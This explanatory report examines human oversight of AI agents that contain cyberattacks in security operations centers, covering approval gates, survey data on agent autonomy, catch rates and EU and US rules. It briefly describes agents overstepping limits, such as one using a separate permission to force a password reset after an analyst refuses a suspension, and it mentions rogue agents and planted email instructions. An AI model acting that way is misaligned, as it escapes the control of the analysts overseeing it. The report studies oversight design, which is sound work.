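# Human oversight of AI agents that respond to cyberattacks in security operations centers

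## What do security operations centers do, and what are they handing to AI agents?

A security operations center (SOC) is the in-house or hired team that monitors an organization's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from security tools of a possible attack. Many are false alarms, so staff spend much of their time working out which ones matter. When one does, they have to act before the intruder gets further.

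Software has long helped with parts of this work. Vendors now also sell AI agents, which are less predictable. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own investigative steps and can use tools to act. Some products sold as AI agents will lock an employee out of an account before any person has looked at the evidence. SOCs are interested because they receive more alerts than their staff can check, and because attacks have become faster. The main questions for human oversight are who can still catch a wrong decision and whether they can do so in time.

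### One stolen password

Suppose a criminal has bought an accountant's email password and logs in with it at three in the morning, from a country where the company has no staff.

The login leaves a record. The SOC's log-correlation system, or SIEM (security information and event management), gathers such records from across the organization and compares them with rules. One rule covers logins from unfamiliar countries. It matches, and the SIEM raises an alert. Nobody decides anything at that moment; the decision came earlier, from whoever wrote the rule and settled how strange a login has to look. A second kind of tool, endpoint detection and response (EDR), watches laptops and servers directly and can act on them. The first warning may also come from a colleague who receives an odd email from the accountant. When Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 practitioners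 what triggers a response from their SOC, 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from users. (The SANS Institute, a training organization, published that survey, and security vendors including Horizon3.ai sponsored it.)

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss an alert, investigate it or escalate it. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labor. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, do the triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate and resolve the harder cases, Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed, and Tier 4 manages the whole operation. So a Tier 1 analyst looks at the login first. If the accountant is on holiday in that country, the alert was a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly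 but legitimate activity set it off. If the analyst dismisses the alert by merely assuming a holiday, and the login was part of a real attack, the dismissal is a false closure.

If the analyst escalates, a Tier 2 analyst looks into what the visitor did after logging in. They check whether a new mailbox rule hides or forwards invoices, whether the same internet address tried other accounts, and whether the EDR shows anything odd on the accountant's laptop. They then decide whether this is an attack and how far it has spread.

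Then someone has to order containment, an action that limits an attack. Here that means suspending the account, ending its open sessions and forcing a new password, and perhaps isolating the laptop from the network. A third kind of tool, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), can carry out these steps by running a playbook, a response procedure written in advance. Who gives the order depends on the organization. Crowley found that some SOCs have their own response team, some pull in staff from elsewhere when an incident starts, and others rely on a separate response group. Many also hire an outside firm to watch at night or to do the first round of triage, so the person who sees the alert may not work for the same company as the person with authority to lock the account. If the order turns out to be wrong, because the accountant really was abroad, the SOC has committed a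 false containment, an action against a legitimate machine, account or service.

Recovery is slower and relies mostly on human judgment. Staff delete whatever the intruder left behind, decide when the account is clean, and restore the accountant's access. They then review what happened and revise the playbook.

### Why an agent is harder to approve in advance than a playbook

Automated containment is older than AI agents. A playbook might suspend an account and open a ticket whenever a login comes from a listed country and the user has no travel on file. A bad playbook will quickly lock out innocent people, but a manager can read it beforehand and know every action it can take and what triggers each one.

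An agent works in a loop. In *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, Vinay (2025) describes a model that reasons about the case, selects an action, calls a tool, observes the result, updates its plan and repeats the process. Given the accountant's login, the agent might look up the internet address, find that it had also connected to two other mailboxes, and investigate those. If the first result had been slightly different, it might have checked the travel calendar and stopped. Because each step depends on the result of the last, nobody can fully specify the agent's actions in advance. Vinay points out that a wrong early hypothesis can also lead an agent to choose a bad query, whose result can then reinforce the hypothesis.

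Engineers can still restrict what the agent does. Vinay describes giving the agent a fixed list of functions it may call, each with a set format for its inputs, and logging every call. An agent with no function for disabling a firewall rule cannot disable one, whatever it concludes. But it can still use a permitted function wrongly, for example by sending a correctly formatted request to suspend the wrong account. An organization can therefore approve the permitted actions and their conditions in advance, much as it approves a playbook, but people have to check the judgment behind each action case by case or infer it from the agent's record.

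### Three powers, and three places for the person

"AI in the SOC" covers at least three different powers. An agent may recommend an action for a person to take, close alerts it judges harmless, or contain a suspected attack, such as by locking an account. An organization can grant any of these without the others, and it probably should consider them separately because their mistakes surface in different ways. A bad recommendation does harm only if somebody follows it. If the agent locks an account by mistake, the user calls the help desk and the SOC finds out. Closing alerts is a larger power than it sounds, because when the agent wrongly closes one, nobody calls to complain, and an intruder can keep reading mail while the alert is listed as resolved.

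The other variable is when a person touches the decision. In *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), UnderDefense, a company that sells managed security services, distinguishes three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the action waits until a person allows it. The waiting point is an approval gate. The agent asks to suspend the accountant's account at 3:04, and the account stays open until somebody answers.
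- With a human on the loop, the agent acts and a person monitors and can step in afterwards. The account goes dark at 3:04, and an analyst has some period, a veto window, in which to reverse that.
- With the human out of the loop, people only audit the logs. Somebody may learn of the suspension next month.

These labels apply to individual decisions, so a single agent can fall under several of them. It might need approval to suspend an account but close hundreds of alerts a day that nobody reviews. Readers therefore learn little from a company's report of "a human in the loop" unless the company specifies which decision the human is in the loop for.

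### What is in use in late 2026

At least two vendors describe products that contain threats without prior approval. Blackpoint Cyber, which serves the firms that run other companies' IT, released an agent in July 2026 for cases almost exactly like the accountant's. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the product watches Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts for suspicious logins and mailbox rules. When its confidence passes a set threshold, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts the open sessions and logs its reasoning. Anything outside that threshold goes to a human analyst. By the company's own figures, containment takes under two minutes on average and took 21 seconds at its fastest. The company also says it ran the model alongside its analysts until the model's recommendations consistently matched their judgment. The announcement doesn't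 say how often the product suspends accounts that haven't been compromised. The product is also more limited than the word "agent" suggests. Like a playbook, it follows a short, fixed list of steps, though a trained model decides when to start them.

Darktrace, a British security company, sells what it calls autonomous response. Its customer story *Protecting the Experience* describes how the software restricted suspicious activity at a hospitality group in real time, before people had investigated, while the tills kept working. This is one success that Darktrace chose to publish, so it shows that the software has worked this way for a customer, but not how often it makes mistakes.

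Other products are harder to classify. In *SOC is evolving to autonomous defense*, Morgan (2026), who runs Splunk's security business, announced new Splunk agents for triage, investigation and response. He invites customers to "defend autonomously" and in the same passage promises approvals, audit trails and humans in control. A buyer could not tell from that passage whether a person must approve before an agent disables an account.

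Vendors also disagree about which actions should require approval. UnderDefense would require it by default for suspending accounts and isolating machines, while Blackpoint Cyber advertises that it suspends accounts without asking first.

### How many organizations allow it

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) provides the most direct figures and a simple scale of autonomy. Darktrace and its research partner AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners across 14 countries in October and November 2025, and asked how much autonomy AI had in their SOC.

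| Level | Meaning on Darktrace's scale | All respondents | Chief information security officers | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Medium | AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Low | AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| None | AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Not sure | | 1% | 0% | 4% |

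The scale is usable but coarse. "High" covers both SOCs where an analyst stands ready to reverse each action and SOCs where nobody is watching. The scale also omits closing alerts, so a team could accurately answer "medium" even if its agent dismisses most alerts without human review, as long as the agent asks before isolating a laptop.

In the last two columns, security chiefs report independent action twice as often as threat analysts do. Darktrace suspects that executives overrate how advanced their own operations are. That is plausible, but the gap may partly reflect differences between organizations, since the two groups do not necessarily work at the same ones. According to Darktrace's methodology, most respondents held leadership roles and only 8% were operators, analysts or incident responders, so if the analysts' answers are more accurate, the headline figure of 14% is somewhat too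 high. But the fieldwork is a year old and predates Blackpoint Cyber's release, so the share may well have grown since.

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a smaller and newer survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, distinguishes more clearly between the powers that SOCs give AI. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs and employs Kohgadai as a marketing director, sponsored the survey, and the firm ViB did the fieldwork. Forty percent of respondents ran AI in their SOC. Thirteen percent limited AI to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it take low-risk actions by itself, and 13% let it take medium-risk ones as well. Nobody granted full unsupervised autonomy. Fifty-seven percent required a person to review every verdict before the alert closed, which suggests that many of the rest let at least some alerts close without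 human review.

The two groups that allow automatic execution total 43%, about three times Darktrace's 14%. Much of the difference may come from who answered each survey. The context suggests that the 43% covers only teams already running AI. If so, it is based on about 100 people and equals roughly 17% of the whole sample. That is close to Darktrace's figure, but the match could be a coincidence, because nearly all of Darktrace's respondents already gave AI some role.

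*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a separate SANS Institute survey, sponsored by Backslash Security, of 536 people whose organizations were using AI or planning to. It reports that 39% used AI for automated incident response, which could include anything from drafting a ticket to cutting a connection. Only 7% of those already using AI for security called their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Bromiley also works for Prophet Security, so the two surveys are less independent than they appear.

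A reasonable estimate is that about one SOC in seven lets AI take some containment action without approval, usually a low-risk one, and that very few let it act without human supervision. Approval before action is still the norm, at least in formal policy.

Security teams seem willing to give AI more independence than they currently allow. In Bromiley's survey, 37% said they were confident in AI's incident-response decisions without human involvement. In a Sapio Research survey of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers, commissioned by Arctic Wolf (2026), another security vendor, 53% trusted AI with narrowly defined actions such as blocking a malicious internet address at the firewall. Compared with the 14% who allow independent action, that 53% suggests room for growth, though Arctic Wolf presents it as a lack of trust.

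Much AI use also falls outside any such arrangement. Crowley found that 79% of SOC practitioners used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them without one, often as individuals and with no agreed way of checking the output. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot and closes the alert based on the answer doesn't pass through an approval gate, because approval gates are part of a workflow.

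Official advice has begun to encourage delegation. On December 1, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that attackers were using AI agents to intrude faster and on a larger scale. Two days later, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency was urging advance authorization and tighter access controls. Giving an AI agent this kind of advance permission amounts to a standing authorization. The agent may take defined actions under defined conditions, and a human decides this before there is any particular login to examine.

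## What makes human oversight meaningful, and does any law require it?

Most SOCs that use AI still want a person to approve containment. Whether this protects anybody depends on what position the approver is in. In this section, oversight counts as meaningful if human review makes the agent's wrong proposals much less likely to go ahead. An analyst who approves everything satisfies the policy but doesn't stop any wrong proposals.

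### Five conditions and a busy shift

To change what an agent does, an analyst needs the authority to refuse its request and the information, time and skill to judge it. The refusal must also take effect. If any of these is missing, the approval step is probably a formality. For example, an analyst who receives 200 containment requests in an eight-hour shift would have an average of at most 2.4 minutes for each.

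Time is the easiest condition to check. An analyst who reviews 200 requests in 480 minutes has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks and no other work. For the accountant's login, that might be enough time to read the agent's summary and look at the travel calendar, but it would not be enough to phone the accountant. Some requests will be obvious and take ten seconds, which leaves more time for the hard ones, but the analyst has to recognize those from a summary that the agent wrote.

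That summary can also leave out information the analyst needs, because it contains only what the agent looked up. If the agent never opened the travel calendar, the analyst has to notice the omission, which is harder than spotting a false statement. Access to the underlying records helps, but at this pace analysts will seldom open them.

An analyst who has formal authority to refuse an agent's requests can still be under pressure to approve them. Suppose the agent asks to disable an account after a suspicious login. If the analyst refuses and the login turns out to be an intruder, others can see from the log who refused. If the analyst approves and it was only an accountant on holiday, the help desk restores the account in the morning and few people remember. A refusal may also require a written reason, while an approval takes one click, which matters to an analyst with 200 requests to get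 through.

Skilled oversight requires the analyst to know both what a compromised account or laptop looks like and what kinds of mistakes this particular agent makes. A junior Tier 1 analyst may know a little about compromises but nothing about the agent's mistakes, especially in the weeks after the vendor updates the model.

The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a refusal can fail in several ways. For example, an analyst might refuse to suspend an account, and the agent might use a separate permission to force a password reset instead. Or the system might let unanswered requests proceed after five minutes, so that a refusal in the sixth minute comes too late. With that default, the "approval gate" only gives analysts a limited time to veto an action, and if they fall behind on the queue, requests go through unread.

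### Control without approving every action

Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons have worked through much the same problem. Campaigners and governments agreed that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" before anyone had settled what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and intended it to apply outside the military too. They argue that being in the loop is not sufficient for control, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part, or may have too little information to do more than press a button by reflex.

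Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control extends a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The account applies both requirements to processes that include machines and treats them as necessary conditions for control.

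They call the first condition tracking. The system's behavior has to follow the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if the facts had been different, the behavior would have been different too. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, until researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background. A similar failure could affect the accountant. An agent that suspends accounts on foreign logins may look accurate for months because most foreign logins at that company happen to be hostile. But the agent is tracking location, so it would also suspend the account of an employee who logs in while on holiday abroad.

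The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody is then in control, even though everyone means well. This could easily happen in a SOC if the vendor's engineers know how often the agent misreads a login but regard each suspension as the customer's decision, while the customer's SOC manager expects to be blamed for mistakes but believes the vendor's marketing.

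Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can control a system while distant from it in time and space, which allows for standing authorizations. But they reject the view that following an approved procedure is enough. The people who authorize the system must really understand it, and the organization must check whether they do. Having control in this sense doesn't make a policy good. For example, a manager who knows that the agent locks out a dozen innocent colleagues a week, and accepts that, is in control of the agent.

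Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliably an agent must respond to the facts, leaving that threshold to be set for each purpose. A SOC can therefore use their conditions to find out where control is missing, but not to certify that it has enough control.

### Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence contradicts. People tend to defer to algorithms when they should not, and when they do override them, they are often wrong to do so. Requiring oversight also makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the vendor and the agency blame the human overseer when the system does harm. On this view, a SOC that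 buys an unreliable agent and assigns an overworked analyst to oversee it is worse off than one that doesn't buy the agent, because the analyst's presence was used to justify the purchase.

Green has since also raised the problem of workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and that people may be poor at judging whether to ban a particular Gmail account. That decision is similar to suspending the accountant's account. Even so, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, both in the White House's framework and in state bills.

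The main reply is that an organization can design and test oversight like any other control, and that failures of untested oversight are weak evidence about oversight that has been tested. Green himself proposes something close to this. He would have agencies show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly want designers to study whether the people in a system are able and motivated to do their part.

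A SOC is a relatively good place to run such a test. Green's evidence comes largely from government decisions such as pretrial detention, where nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A SOC can plant proposals it knows to be wrong in the analyst's queue and count how many the analyst refuses. Blackpoint Cyber's side-by-side trial tested the model but not the reviewers. A result holds only for the conditions of the test, so an analyst who does well with 40 requests a shift may do badly with 200. The organization also has to be willing to withdraw the agent or hire more people if the result is poor.

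### The catch rate

Such a test yields a catch rate, the share of an agent's wrong proposals that the human reviewer stops. Take the analyst with 200 proposals, and assume for illustration that 5% of the proposals are wrong and that the analyst catches 30% of the wrong ones. The number of wrong actions that go through is

200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 7.

At a 5% error rate, the agent makes ten mistakes during the analyst's shift. The analyst stops three, and the other seven cut off legitimate users or machines with a person's approval on record. Reducing the agent's error rate to 3.5% would prevent as many mistakes as the analyst's review.

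Review can do net harm even when the reviewer catches a respectable share of the errors, because the reviewer may also refuse correct proposals, which the catch rate doesn't count. Here 190 of the 200 proposals are correct. If the analyst wrongly refuses 2% of those, about four real attacks continue longer than necessary. If a false containment and a blocked containment do equal harm, three wrong refusals cancel the three catches. If letting an intruder continue is five times as bad, a single wrong refusal outweighs all three.

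| Reviewer | Proposals approved, of 200 | False containments stopped, of 10 | Correct containments refused, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 30%, refuses nothing correct | 197 | 3 | 0 |
| Catches 30%, refuses 2% of correct ones | 193 | 3 | 4 |
| Catches 90%, refuses nothing correct | 191 | 9 | 0 |

A SOC can read the approval rate from its logs, but the rate is a poor guide to how well reviewers judge proposals. The reviewers in the last two rows approve almost the same number of proposals, though one catches three times as many errors as the other and blocks no real containment.

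A catch rate measured on only a few errors is also imprecise. If a reviewer stops three out of ten wrong proposals, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the SOC plants 100 wrong proposals and the reviewer stops 30, the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 40%. As agents improve, natural errors become rarer, and planted ones may be the only practical way to learn whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

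### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted as Regulation 2024/1689, is the closest legal equivalent of the five conditions. It applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with oversight measures that fit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

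Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. This requirement is unusual in a statute, and it partly anticipates Green's objection. But it is weak, because an analyst can know about automation bias and still approve the seven wrong containments. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and it does not expressly require that the overseer have enough time for each decision, the condition our analyst most clearly fails to meet.

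### Are SOC tools high-risk?

AI agents that respond to cyberattacks are mostly not classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The most relevant high-risk category is critical infrastructure, which covers "safety components" of electricity and water supply, critical digital infrastructure and the like. But Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

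The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, keep that distinction. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft separates safety components, which directly protect infrastructure from physical harm, from cybersecurity components. An AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks is not a safety component, but one that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load and stability is. To be high-risk, the system must also be used by an officially designated "critical entity", so the same product can be high-risk at one company and not at another. A tool that did both jobs would presumably not count as used "solely" for cybersecurity.

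AI can also be high-risk, though more narrowly, as a safety component of a regulated product, such as machinery or a lift, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. According to a legal blog's summary, *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the draft guidelines treat cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope here, depending on its influence over hazardous processes. The European Commission also explains that a component can qualify because its malfunction would endanger people, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. A security agent built into an industrial robot might therefore qualify, but one that monitors office email accounts would not.

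The remaining route to high-risk status is employment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that an AI system can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, as long as its output heavily influences how the employer evaluates workers. Some SOCs score employees' behavior to find insiders who steal data. If the employer uses those scores in disciplinary decisions, the tool may have become high-risk without anyone in the SOC noticing.

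Article 14 does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July to postpone it. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed areas, including critical infrastructure and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

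One duty does apply to an ordinary European SOC. The Act originally required everyone who deploys AI to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus softened this, and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A training session on how the agent fails would count towards this duty, but the Act would still not require the SOC to give an analyst the power to refuse.

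Data-protection law may also require human oversight in some cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing access to work email for a few hours probably isn't significant enough, but having a bank account frozen automatically might be. Green argues that such rules create a perverse incentive, because an organization can try to avoid them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output.

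### In the United States, mostly advice

American agencies have published a good deal on AI and security in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary. CISA can issue directives that bind federal civilian agencies. Its bulletin on attackers' AI agents refers to one, but as CISA describes it there, that directive is about which security updates to install first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on several documents relevant to SOCs. It has circulated a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its widely used cybersecurity framework to AI and includes AI-assisted defense. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) also list "control overlays" for AI agents, which are sets of security controls selected for one type of system. NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space* outlines two planned lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems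 and the other on AI misuse and malfunction. An agent that isolates the wrong server has malfunctioned, but the second line of work concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, so a false containment at an ordinary company may be too small to be covered.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling rogue agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) The practices range from preparation and detection to shutdown, recovery and notifying the government. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the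 document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models.

A SOC could directly adopt several practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend: giving agents only the access their task needs, limiting their network connections to an approved list, building a fast way to stop them, and testing all of this before deployment. The agencies' definition of a "control incident" fits SOC work less well, because it mainly excludes the most likely ways for a SOC agent to do damage. It requires significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. An agent that mistakenly suspends the wrong account while doing its assigned job within its permissions doesn't meet this definition, because it hasn't compromised any control. The definition also excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an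 attacker planted in, say, an email, because the agencies count those actions as instructed.

Earlier advice is more directly relevant and much more cautious. On May 1, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, released guidance on adopting AI agents. They recommend using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never granting them broad or unrestricted access. They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

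That is in tension with CISA's more recent call for advance authorization, which Eddy reported. The two can be reconciled if containment counts as low-risk, and some of it plausibly does. Suspending one accountant's email account at three in the morning does little harm if the agent is wrong, but isolating the server that handles every employee's login could do much more. Neither piece of advice is binding, so each SOC has to decide for itself which containment actions are low-risk.

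## How many alerts and decisions can analysts really check?

The analyst with 200 containment requests had 2.4 minutes for each, assuming no other work. Most SOCs already get far more alerts than their staff can read, and an agent's requests add to that load. The best-known figure for the problem, that 99% of alerts are false, is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where the 99% comes from

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of which were outsourced providers. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Eighteen thought that detection and early analysis need a human in the loop.

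A lead analyst interviewed at a British security provider estimated that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and said the team still had to look at them. Survey respondents who gave a proportion differed widely. One said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The meaning of "false positive" also matters. Alahmadi and colleagues found that SOC staff use the term both for false alarms, in which the tool reports a security event that never happened, and for benign triggers, which are real but harmless events, such as an accountant logging in while on holiday. In one of their examples, a customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Staff at the SOC felt they could not switch the rule off.

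Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and so does not measure how well the tools work. This is plausible, but it rests on what other interviewees said about their own alerts, and the lead analyst gave no breakdown of the figure.

The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers affects what an AI agent could fix. Better detection software can reduce false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organization. At one SOC, analysts investigated a surge of odd network traffic until they learned that the networking team, which sat next to them, had installed a new tool. An agent couldn't have explained the traffic either unless somebody had recorded the installation where it could look.

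In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) seemed to find the opposite. Of the eight analysts and ten managers they interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue for them. A more common complaint, from 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that they could not see which devices were on the network.

Both findings can be true, because frequent false positives may not be a major problem if the SOC keeps adjusting its rules, as all of Kokulu's interviewees did by hand. The type of SOC may also matter. Only five of Kokulu's 18 interviewees worked for outsourced SOCs, compared with about half of Alahmadi's. Outsourced analysts often know less about the customer's business, and some told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on anything suspicious for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Some of the disagreement may also come from how the studies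 label problems, since Kokulu and colleagues list poor visibility as a cause of false positives. Both samples are small, and both teams recruited partly through their own contacts, so neither study can be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Adjusting the rules also has a drawback. One manager in Kokulu's study offered to eliminate every false positive, but warned that the SOC would then miss some real attacks.

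### What one SOC's records show

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at the SOC of a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. Two of the SOC's analysts helped them work out what had triggered the alerts in about the last 19 months of the data.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
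|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

Benign triggers are the largest group, as Alahmadi's interviewees would have predicted. The 49% is a minimum because Yang and colleagues counted only clear cases. Many benign triggers came from security tests that the center had arranged itself.

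Even the 0.01% figure overstates how visible real attacks are. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks. In one, an intruder broke into a badly configured database server and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which produced 1,101 alerts. The other two attacks produced 13 between them. In one of these, somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised a single alert on a day with almost 25,000.

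Sorting the alerts took a lot of manual work, even with help from the SOC's own analysts, partly because the SOC had not documented all of its legitimate activity. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a SOC member had set up but not documented.

The SOC had nine members. Its automatic blocking dealt with 45% of alerts, which left about 13,764 a day. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only on these alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each. Presumably they handled most of the alerts in bulk or not at all.

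Analysts also have to sleep. On the night of the database attack, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., but an analyst did not recognize the attack and cut off the server until 7:11. In 20 years of the center's incident reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. An agent that works all night would have an obvious advantage outside working hours.

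Analysts would have missed some attacks even if they had read every alert. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four did not show up in the network alerts, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. Yang and colleagues warn that their data come from one SOC with an unusually open research network, and from one type of monitoring tool, so their percentages may not hold for an ordinary company.

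### How many alerts there are in 2026

More recent figures come mostly from vendors. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 security staff for a report it released in February 2026. According to Techzine, respondents received an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, and 63% of alerts went unaddressed. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* describes an earlier Vectra survey, in which respondents received 4,484 alerts a day and 67% went unaddressed.

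The number of alerts has fallen by a third across these surveys, while the unaddressed share has barely changed. If the figures are accurate, teams used to handle about 1,480 alerts a day and now handle about 1,100. Each survey had different respondents, so this decline may not be real, but the figures give little support to the idea that fewer alerts will let staff catch up. AI had not solved the problem either, although 76% of respondents to Vectra AI (2026) said that AI agents or assistants already handled more than a tenth of their workload.

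Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* cites a much lower figure from 2026 research by Microsoft and the analyst firm Omdia, in which 42% of alerts went uninvestigated. The surveys may count differently. An alert that software suppresses automatically could be "addressed" in one survey and "uninvestigated" in another. Tools also differ in what they count as one alert. One tool may raise 200 alerts for 200 scanned machines, while another combines them into one. Vectra's figure of 3,000 is a usable round number for a calculation, but it should not be read as a measurement of the typical SOC.

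Companies' own use of AI is now adding alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security provider's analysis of 16.9 million alerts from its customers' systems. Only 0.43%, or about 73,000, were related to AI tools, but the monthly number of these rose by 685% between February and June. Coding agents open command shells, read stored credentials and download packages, much as an intruder would. The provider classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its safeguards off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

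### Why an accurate rule still produces mostly noise

Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day, and ten of them use stolen passwords. A detection rule flags 99% of the stolen-password logins and 1% of the legitimate ones. When the rule raises an alert, how likely is it that the password was stolen?

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(stolen | alert) = P(alert | stolen) × P(stolen) ÷ [P(alert | stolen) × P(stolen) + P(alert | legitimate) × P(legitimate)]

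= (0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999)

≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

If 10 of 100,000 logins are by intruders, a rule that is right 99% of the time will catch nearly all 10, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 legitimate logins. About 99% of its alerts will therefore be false alarms. People who overlook how rare intrusions are, and guess that such an alert is probably real, commit the base-rate fallacy.

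In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to security. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. For two-thirds of alerts to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. Catching fewer intrusions would matter much less, since a detector that caught 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate would still produce 58% real alerts.

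For the logins too, if the rule wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate logins instead of 1%, about 9% of its alerts are real, and at 0.01% about half are. This is a strong argument for using AI in triage, because an agent that checks the travel calendar can filter out many alerts on legitimate logins that the rule cannot.

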